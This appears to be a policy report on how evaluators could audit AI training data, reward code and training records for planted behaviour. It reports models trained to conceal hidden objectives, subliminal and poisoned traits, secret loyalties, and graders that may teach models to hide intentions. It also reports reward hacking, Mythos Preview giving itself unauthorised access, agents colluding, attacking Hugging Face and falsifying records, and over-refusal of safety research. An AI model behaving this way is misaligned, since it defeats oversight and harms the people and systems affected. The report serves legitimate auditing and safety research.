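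The researchers then trained the model to conceal its behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the model never admitted to it when asked directly, and that auditors could not recognise the biases from its answers because the biases were fictional.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to FAI, the auditors succeeded only when they had both the model's weights and its training data, and the team that could only query the model failed. Marks and colleagues report that the successful teams' techniques included prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, analysis of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can interpret.

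The exercise is only limited evidence that data access helps. The successful teams had the weights as well as the data, so their success doesn't show how much either helped on its own. Only one team was limited to queries, so a difference in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

The data were also unusually helpful because Marks and colleagues planted the objective partly through documents that described the supposed biases in plain language. An auditor who noticed the model's focus on reward models could search the corpus for that term and find these descriptions. A competent attacker would try not to leave such documents, and a goal that emerged by accident would not come with a written description.

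Other researchers have since recovered part of the objective without reading the training documents. *Diff Mining* looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made a model more likely to predict. In a public Llama 3.3 replica of the Anthropic model, it found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "AI" was among the top results, a clue to what the biases had in common. An evaluator who can compare a model before and after fine-tuning may therefore be able to learn some of what is in the fine-tuning data without seeing it.

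*AuditBench* repeats this kind of exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in versions of Llama 3.3. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model to conceal it, for a total of 56 models. The agent investigated each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

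The agent won 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% with its best tool, which had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that analysed the model's internals helped less.

The results also varied with how the behaviours were planted. The agent's success rate, averaged across all the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had also gone through the more effective concealment training. The Anthropic exercise used descriptive documents, so its planted behaviour may have been relatively easy to find even with the teams' other methods.

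None of the tools let the agent search the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues have published that data along with the models, so someone could add a search tool and measure how much it helps, a comparison the Anthropic exercise lacked.

### Traits that pass through innocent data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the most awkward finding for anyone who hopes to detect planted behaviour by reading the data. In their experiments, one model passed a trait to another through data that had no visible connection with the trait.

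*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before. An evaluator could read every line of this dataset and find only entries such as "845, 778, 982".

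Banerjee and Aarne note that subliminal learning works only if the teacher and student derive from the same base model. An attacker who posts text from an unrelated model should therefore have no effect. But developers often train a new model on text from one of their own earlier models, and subliminal learning can occur if both share a base.

The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. Nief and colleagues studied it mainly in Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It appeared when they used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

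The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. The student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the fine-tuning, but in only 13% when it used none. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

These results suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to plant a behaviour in an open model, but they may not apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through the company's service. OpenAI doesn't say how that service trains a model, so outsiders can't tell whether the LoRA explanation applies, but an evaluator with access to the training code could.

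Although inspecting the numbers reveals nothing, a record of which model wrote them would be useful. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep such a record for every synthetic sample. The evaluator could then see which data came from a model closely related to the new one, and examine that model for unwanted traits. Some synthetic data might also contain visible signs of tampering. One of the *AuditBench* models hides messages about AI welfare in its output, as numerical character codes, when its task appears to be writing training data. A search for strings of such codes would probably find them.

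Attackers have other ways to make poisoned data look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, which got past defenders who knew exactly what behaviour the attacker was trying to plant. They also mention inductive backdoors, which arise when a model generalises from individually harmless examples. They know of no technique that detects Phantom Transfer, inductive backdoors or subliminal learning. Souly and colleagues describe another method, in which the attacker teaches a model a secret response to a particular prompt without putting either in the corpus, so searching for them would find nothing.

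Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. It is a different problem because the harmful data may be easy to see while their effect is hard to foresee. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

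An evaluator who inspected that dataset would see code with security flaws and might reasonably predict that the model would write more of it, but few people would have predicted the hostile answers. A filter for violent or abusive text would have passed the whole dataset. If the evaluator had tested the model first, access to the data could help explain the hostile answers, because the insecure code would be an obvious thing to remove before retraining.

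### Secret loyalties in models that governments buy

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. Unlike a simple backdoor, it needs no fixed trigger. An analyst's AI assistant might, for example, play down intelligence that would embarrass a certain government. Banerjee and Aarne counted foreign states, company insiders and misaligned AI systems among those who might plant such a loyalty. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and ability to scheme on someone's behalf, but thought models might soon acquire both.

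Governments have reason to worry because they now buy these models on a large scale. According to FAI, the US government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, and the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies that year. FAI's commentary argues that CAISI and the security agencies have a strong incentive to check models for loyalty to foreign powers or AI companies, but little incentive to check for loyalty to the president or other executive officials. A company that depends on the executive branch for contracts and chip export licences might build in a bias towards it without being asked.

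FAI therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. In another version of the commentary, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science. FAI says the evaluator should have adequate access, but it doesn't specifically ask for the training data. The work it describes is mostly testing models.

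Banerjee and Aarne make the more direct case for data audits, which they treat as one of four necessary defences, along with securing the developer's computers, examining the trained model and monitoring it in use. But none of their four recommendations to the US government would give officials a right to inspect training data. They propose exercises in which experts try to poison frontier models, voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing information about threats, and new research programmes. A government buying a model could instead ask for access to its training data in the contract.

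A little experimental evidence supports checking the data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that tests of models with planted loyalties mostly failed to detect them, while an AI monitor that read samples of the training data flagged some poisoned examples. However, the poisoned examples made up at least 3% of the data, and the result rests on a handful of flags. In the 250-document study, the poisoned share was as low as 0.00016%, and a monitor reading small samples would almost certainly have missed it.

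FAI warns that the access a government needs to check a model for hidden loyalties could also help it shape the model's behaviour. Read-only access is less dangerous than permission to change the data, but an official who has studied the corpus and its filters knows what sort of document would get through. Inspection could also miss a loyalty planted by the developer, who could leave the relevant documents out of the copy shown to the evaluator.

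## What does training code show that data and weights do not?

Training code shows what a developer's programs did with the data and which behaviour they rewarded, neither of which an evaluator can reliably work out from the data or weights. The clearest example is whether the programs that score a model during reinforcement learning receive its written reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed this reasoning to some of their scoring programs. Code is much less useful for predicting behaviour, because even developers who can read all their code are sometimes surprised by what their models learn.

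### Graders that see the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training and behavioural testing.

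In reinforcement learning (RL), the reward code often passes the model's work to a grader, another AI model that scores it. Suppose a coding model can't fix a bug and writes in its reasoning that it will rig the test instead. A grader that reads this reasoning will probably give the work a low score. Training then makes the model less likely to rig tests, but also less likely to write that it is doing so. If the model learns only to stop writing about it, the rigging becomes harder to catch.

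Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from graders. OpenAI does, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report on OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems. An evaluator can't confirm from the finished model that a developer succeeded, because a model that never considers cheating and a model that has learned not to mention it may write equally innocent-looking reasoning. Transcripts from training may not settle it either, because they show what the model wrote but not necessarily which parts the grader received. Where they don't show this, the evaluator needs the code that assembles the grader's input and logs of what that code sent.

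Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The error occurred in office work, a small set of science and engineering tasks, and tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

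Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without being detected, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error had some effect on abilities like this, but Mythos Preview is far more capable than its predecessors, which might explain the whole increase. An evaluator with only the model could have measured the change, but would have needed the code or an admission from Anthropic to know that the error was a possible cause.

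*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critique published on the Alignment Forum, describes an earlier error that exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

The critique suggests that someone should have read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8% of episodes were affected, that reader would have had about a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of missing the error. The earlier error was far rarer, so someone reading 100 samples would have missed it about 99% of the time, and would have needed about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

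A program can search for rare cases faster. It takes a recorded episode, changes only the reasoning, reruns the reward code and checks whether the score moves by more than its usual random variation. This requires an evaluator to be able to run the reward code as well as read it. According to the critique, a fairly reliable checking process would take a couple of person-weeks, though its description of how Anthropic works is explicitly speculative.

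OpenAI used an automated search of past training runs to discover that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL), according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood, an AI safety research group, reviewed OpenAI's account before publication. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes.

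OpenAI concluded that showing graders the model's reasoning probably had little effect. The graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and OpenAI's measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed, but described a case that both checks would miss. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those, the penalty would apply to 0.0015% of all episodes, too few to change either measurement. The model might still learn to stop mentioning it. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at roughly 3%.

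It could not be more precise, partly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret, and 0.0015% of an enormous number of episodes may be a lot of training. An evaluator could get the number of episodes from the run's configuration and logs. They would still have to judge how much training it takes to make a model hide something, and Redwood thinks most published experiments on this may have used less training than OpenAI's affected episodes provided.

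Some readers of the Alignment Forum critique disagreed about whether Anthropic's error mattered. One argued that the reasoning would not have changed the scores, because the reward on these tasks depended on whether the model completed the job. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet, for example, would ignore any reasoning. Another replied that graders often work from broad instructions and would naturally penalise a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic reports that in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, a kind of reward model, so the first argument can't cover every episode. An evaluator with the code could count how many of the affected tasks used each kind of scoring.

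### Other safety questions that the code can answer

The filter code shows what the developer removed from the data at each stage. Anthropic says it uses canary strings to keep public tests of its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) out of training. These are unique strings of characters that a test's creators put in its files so that developers can recognise and discard copies. An evaluator could see from the code which strings the filter looks for and whether it ran on the fine-tuning data as well as on web pages.

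The code that orders and repeats the data determines how many times the model trained on a hazardous document, and when. A virology protocol might appear once in the corpus but be used seven times in training, which would make the model more likely to memorise it. The code that computes the loss determines whether the model learned to predict the protocol at all, because it can leave chosen words out of the loss, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

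For reinforcement learning, the evaluator needs the environments. Each consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the code that scores the attempt. The main safety question is whether a model can get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, because training would then reward the cheating.

Anthropic checks its environments for such weaknesses before training. It found and fixed many in Mythos Preview's environments, but knows it missed some. It also monitors training, and tested a key part of the monitoring system on a set of realistic reward hacks. That part caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. One hack it did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. An evaluator with access to the grader could test for this directly by submitting confident wrong answers and counting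 how many it accepts.

Published descriptions of scoring code can be misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a public benchmark in which a model has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data. Some agents soon worked out how to produce the secret data without breaking in. But according to Wijk and colleagues, these agents had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the data, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check. This was a test rather than training, but an evaluator who relied on a paper to judge a training environment could make the same mistake.

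Configuration files list the datasets and environments used in a training run, and their proportions. The proportions can explain a behaviour that no single example would. For instance, Anthropic noticed that a model was refusing too many requests to help with AI safety research. It traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing safety datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. Someone who read each dataset separately might have found nothing wrong. The proportions would have been a clue, though Anthropic also had to show that the style of the prompts was causing the refusals.

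### Tracing an incident to its cause

On 28 July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a proposal for investigating what in a model's training led it to do something harmful. According to The Decoder's summary, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether a behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

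Investigators would search the training data with AI classifiers to find out how often similar incidents had occurred during training. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. This is the most direct way to establish a cause, but it could be very expensive for a frontier model.

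The next day, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for a real investigation. About 1,200 OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym were supposed to be isolated from one another, but earlier that month they had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. The table compares the access the investigators had with what METR had proposed.

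| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Questions about both the behaviour and its causes in training | Seven agreed questions, with causes in training out of scope |
| Ability to run every model involved | No access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
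| Interviews with staff | Discussions with nine researchers |
| Classifiers run over the training data | Not part of the investigation |
| Ablation tests | Not part of the investigation |

This was generous in some respects. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and twice invited the investigators back to see more data. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, so the investigators could reconstruct what the agents did and identify an immediate cause. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

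Wijk and colleagues could not determine why the agents were so willing to work together. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it, but this was outside the investigation's agreed scope. The environments and reward code from that training would show whether an agent could earn points by following another agent's requests, and whether it lost points for following improper ones.

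OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If the agents that used them got higher scores, training would have reinforced this behaviour. An investigator could check for this by comparing the rewards of episodes with and without such messages, but that comparison was also out of scope.

Another open question is why the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned during training that scorers don't look at reasoning, or may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or elsewhere. The reward code would at least show whether the first explanation is possible. The investigators also could not examine whether the internal model had produced training data for other models. If it had, those models might have learned some of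 its behaviors.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it removed some context on how it had trained and used the internal model, citing intellectual property. The investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had little legal backing. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. A government evaluator with a legal right to the training records would not have depended on OpenAI's invitation.

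Being able to run the model would also have helped. Anthropic recreated one of its own hacking incidents in a simulation and ran two newer models through it. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, Claude Mythos 5, but still at rates that concerned the company. A replay like this shows whether newer models still misbehave, but not what in the original model's training caused the problem.

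### The limits of reading code

Training code shows what a developer rewarded, but a model may learn something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Anyone reading the reward code would have expected it to look for coins. An evaluator would have to move the coin and watch the agent to discover the mistake.

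Anthropic had a more serious surprise with Mythos Preview, which in early internal use sometimes gave itself access it was not supposed to have or took destructive shortcuts to finish a task. Anthropic had all the code and data, and its monitoring had shown loosely similar reward hacking during training, but it could not tell how this would carry over to real use. It attributes the behaviour mainly to accidental generalisation that it would not expect to see directly in the training data. The most worrying examples had not come up in its tests either. A government evaluator with a few weeks to read the same code would be unlikely to do better.

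The amount of code is another obstacle. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* speculates that many teams were writing environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking all of them. The code also changes during a model's development. Anthropic added several new environments to Mythos Preview's training after those early problems, so an evaluator who had copied the code a month earlier would have missed them. Evaluators should ask for the dated version used at each stage, with proof that it is the one that ran. They should read the reward code, the graders' instructions and the configuration files first.

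Evaluators often read a model's reasoning to interpret its behaviour in tests. Before relying on that reasoning, they need to know whether graders penalised candid reasoning during training, because the developer may have accidentally trained the model to hide its intentions. A company might reply that evaluators should just test the model, since, as Cen and Alur argue, only the trained model is the actual system. That is right for most questions about what a model can do, but it is a weaker reply when the model may have learned to hide its intentions.

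## How can an evaluator tell that the data and code shown were the ones used?

An evaluator can't yet be sure. A developer could train on one corpus and show the evaluator a cleaner one, or could leave out a file by accident. In tests on small language models, researchers' methods catch large substitutions with fairly little computation, but they miss small additions and don't work for reinforcement learning. Secure hardware and cryptography may eventually give stronger guarantees, but for now an evaluator would also need dated records, interviews with staff and the threat of penalties.

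### Huawei's source code

The closest government precedent is the UK's examination of software from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the government. Huawei owns the centre, but its staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired a board that reported on the centre's work every year.

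The centre's staff read the source code that programmers write, but phone networks run binaries, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. An inspector can learn about the network from the source code only if that code produced the binary. The centre therefore tried to build each product itself and compare the result with what Huawei had shipped, a test called binary equivalence.

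The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). A delivery team had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei didn't promise the full code until December 2016, and finished delivering it in 2017. The centre had spent years reviewing incomplete code. An AI developer could leave out files in the same way without meaning to deceive anyone.

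The full code also showed that Huawei itself could not reliably build the same binary twice. By 2018, Huawei and the centre had made the build repeatable for one of four trial products, which the HCSEC Oversight Board said took significant effort from all sides. No British operator could use that version at the time, because it depended on other software their networks didn't have.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* traced the failures to poor record-keeping and old tools. Some compilers gave different results from the same input. Build machines still held files from earlier jobs, and components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks. It offered only "limited assurance" about the equipment.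 The NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds, though each match was still a special project rather than a normal part of Huawei's process. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that Huawei had met expectations for eight builds in 2020 and had committed to extending this to all the network products it sold in the UK.

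The government's stated reason for banning Huawei from 5G networks was the effect of new US sanctions, not the matching problem. After a review of the sanctions, ministers decided in July 2020 that operators must remove Huawei's equipment by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) explains that the sanctions cut Huawei off from American semiconductor technology, so the NCSC could no longer manage the security of its products.

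Getting from the first attempt to eight matched builds took eight years, with around 40 full-time staff and a company that mostly cooperated. Reading the unmatched code was still worthwhile. In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position. If the evaluator finds virology protocols in the corpus a developer provides, the finding is credible because the developer had no reason to plant them. Finding none tells the evaluator little without evidence that the model was trained on that corpus.

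### Proof of training data

Training an AI model is the equivalent of building the binary. An evaluator could retrain the model from the data and code provided and compare the weights, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a set of checks that need less computing power, called proof of training data. The developer gives the evaluator a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, training code, settings and checkpoints. The evaluator then tests whether that transcript could have produced the model.

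The first check concerns the order of the data. Before training, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of every document and combines the hashes into a seed:

seed = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a random number that lets the developer repeat an experiment with a different seed. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later deletes one virology protocol from the corpus it shows the evaluator, the seed changes and gives a completely different order, which the checkpoints won't fit.

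The developer saves checkpoints during training, as most developers already do. In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments.

The evaluator then tests each checkpoint's memory of recent data. Models predict text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. For a document d and a checkpoint W,

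memory(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Suppose a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.20 on documents that the developer held out of training, and 3.12 on documents from the segment that the developer says it trained on just before that checkpoint. The difference, 0.08, measures the checkpoint's memory of that segment. If the developer did train on the segment then, the difference should be close to zero at the previous checkpoint and highest at this one. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in open models of up to a billion parameters. It was clearer in larger models, but weaker near the end of training.

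The evaluator needs only about 1% of the documents in each segment for this test. According to Choi and colleagues, the memory and ordering checks take 1.3% of the computing power used for training.

A related calculation puts an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The evaluator finds the memory-gain threshold that 10% of held-out documents fall below, then measures what share of the declared documents also fall below it. If 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment (4 ÷ 10). A high figure is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove cheating, because the true share may be lower.

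To check a suspicious segment of training, the evaluator loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance each moved from the earlier checkpoint. If both moved 10 units and ended up 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The evaluator accepts the segment if the error is no larger than honest re-runs usually produce.

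| Cheat | How the evaluator could catch it |
|---|---|
| Choosing starting weights, or crafting data, so that a false run ends at the real model | The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data |
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the second run's early data | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints have no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints by averaging real ones | The invented checkpoints lack the expected memory of recent data |
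| Skipping some of the declared data | Too many declared documents show little memory gain; a re-run confirms it |
| Adding undeclared data throughout the run, or a lot of it in a few segments | Re-running a random segment, or one where the weights changed unusually much |
| Adding a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments | Not caught |
| Making small direct edits to the weights | Not caught |
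| Misreporting settings, such as how fast the model learned, to mask other changes | Possibly not caught; untested |

Added data is the hardest case because the evaluator can't test whether a model has memorized documents that the developer has hidden. In the GPT-2 experiment, adding 5% computer code to one segment of web text made the weights change noticeably more than usual, and a re-run confirmed the discrepancy.

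A developer that showed the evaluator a filtered corpus but trained on the unfiltered one would therefore run a real risk of being caught. The keyword screen in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of web documents, so the hidden data would add about 9% to the declared corpus, spread over the whole run. A developer that secretly added 1,000 virology protocols to a billion documents would almost certainly go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, which may involve very little data.

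The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the training data consists of the model's own attempts at tasks and doesn't exist until training is under way, so the developer can't hash it in advance. An evaluator would have to rely on logs for this stage, in which Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to graders.

### How many segments to re-run

If nothing points to a particular segment, the evaluator has to choose at random, and the sampling formula used earlier for hazardous documents applies. If the developer altered 1% of the segments, the chance that 299 random ones are all clean is about

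0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

so re-running 299 segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered segment. In a run of 10,000 segments, that is 3% of the training. For Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining, it would mean roughly a day and a half on the same computers.

The evaluator has to re-run many more segments if the developer concentrates the alteration in a few of them. For a 95% chance of finding an altered segment, the evaluator would have to re-run about 2,590 of 10,000 segments if ten were altered. If only one was altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of segments re-run, so the evaluator would have to re-run 9,500. That would take nearly 45 days for the Olmo model and be almost as much work as repeating the whole run.

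One segment can contain a lot of data. The GPT-2 experiment processed 491,520 tokens in every training step, more than enough to fit the 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study.

The evaluator must also choose the segments after receiving all the checkpoints, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could make sure those segments were clean. The last checkpoint must match the weights of the model that customers use, and the evaluator has to repeat this comparison whenever the developer updates the model. HCSEC had a similar burden in 2019, when four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station.

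### Why honest re-runs differ

Even an honest developer's re-run won't match the original exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use for training, split each large calculation among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types of GPU divide the work differently, partly because their memory differs in size and speed, and so add numbers in a different order. Software settings can make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across types. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that produces 0 on one Nvidia chip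 and 0.0020 on another. Such differences accumulate over a long training run, so the same training on two types of GPU can produce models that have similar accuracy but answer many individual questions differently.

Choi and colleagues allow for rounding noise by accepting any re-run within a tolerance. This is practical, but a developer could make small alterations that the evaluator can't distinguish from the noise. The evaluator also needs hardware similar to the developer's, which may be expensive or proprietary. They suggest that the developer could instead re-run a chosen segment itself and save more frequent checkpoints, so that the evaluator has only a short stretch to repeat.

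Later work tries to remove the noise. *Hawkeye* describes two approaches, disabling the hardware features that cause it and rounding intermediate results so that small errors don't build up. If one chip computes 0.1999 and another 0.2001, rounding both to 0.2 makes them agree. Numbers close to a rounding boundary can still round to different values, so the developer and the evaluator need a rule for those cases. With exact agreement, any difference would be evidence of a change, and an evaluator who re-ran the right segment would detect even one hidden document.

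### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's operating system can't read or alter. Manufacturers mostly built these into ordinary processors until Nvidia extended them to GPUs, according to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). They can keep data confidential, but their support for attestation matters more here. In attestation, the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

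An evaluator who had read the training code could compute its measurement and compare it with the signed one. That would address the problem HCSEC had with Huawei, at least for the code. Attesting the software doesn't by itself identify the data, so the training program would also have to hash each document as it read it and keep a signed list of the hashes. The developer would have to set this up before training began.

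The overhead may be acceptable on new chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that secure GPUs added less than 7% overhead when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none with a 70-billion-parameter one. Those figures are for using a model. The overhead could be much higher in training, where many GPUs constantly exchange results.

According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), full training inside a secure processor is often impractical on older equipment, especially for large models. The paper proposes keeping the model and the checking program in a small secure processor while ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations. The secure processor then repeats a random sample of those calculations. This is again spot-checking, so it could still miss rare alterations.

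According to the survey, attestation also requires users to trust the hardware maker, and to trust the cloud company to protect the machines from physical tampering. If a frontier developer runs its own data centre, an evaluator would have to trust the developer it is inspecting to protect the machines.

Cryptographic proofs avoid that dependence. A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a developer prove that it had trained a model as claimed, without revealing the data or the weights. In 2023 Choi and colleagues dismissed cryptographic methods as impractically slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimated proving times for 14 model configurations, the largest with 13 billion parameters, but did not prove a full training run for any of them. It timed individual operations on synthetic data, one 512-token sequence at a time, and added up the measurements to match each model's size. The 5.5 trillion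 tokens used to train Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would fill about 11 billion such sequences. A government shouldn't plan on using these proofs for frontier models soon.

### Cheaper checks

Repeating the data filtering costs much less than repeating the training. An evaluator would pick 10,000 documents at random from the raw crawl, run the developer's filter on them and check whether the documents that pass are the same ones from the sample that appear in the final corpus. The evaluator would probably discover a missing blocklist or the wrong version of a classifier within a day. This check is the data pipeline's equivalent of testing for binary equivalence. HCSEC discovered that it was missing code only when it tried to build something, and an evaluator who only reads the filter code could also fail to notice that some is missing.

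Logs are more convincing if the developer made them before anyone asked. At the start of every training run, a developer could send the evaluator a single hash covering the whole list of documents, the code and the settings. This would take almost no work. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents, and it would change if the developer later substituted another corpus. It wouldn't prove that the developer trained on the hashed files, but the evaluator could compare those files with records from other systems, such as which storage folders the training computers opened.

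Compute accounting compares the computing power that the declared training run would need with the amount the developer used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁴ operations. If data centre records showed twice as much, the developer would have to explain the difference, which might come from failed runs and experiments. The method can expose a large undeclared training run but not a small one, since a 1% error is equivalent to training on 55 billion tokens, about 100 times the size of a large open fine-tuning dataset.

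Engineers can explain things that the files don't show, such as why a dataset disappeared from the list two weeks before the audit. It helps to interview them separately and to start with the people who ran the pipeline. Replacing a whole corpus would probably require many employees to stay silent, and any of them could become a whistleblower if the law protected them. But one person could leave out a single file, and colleagues might never notice.

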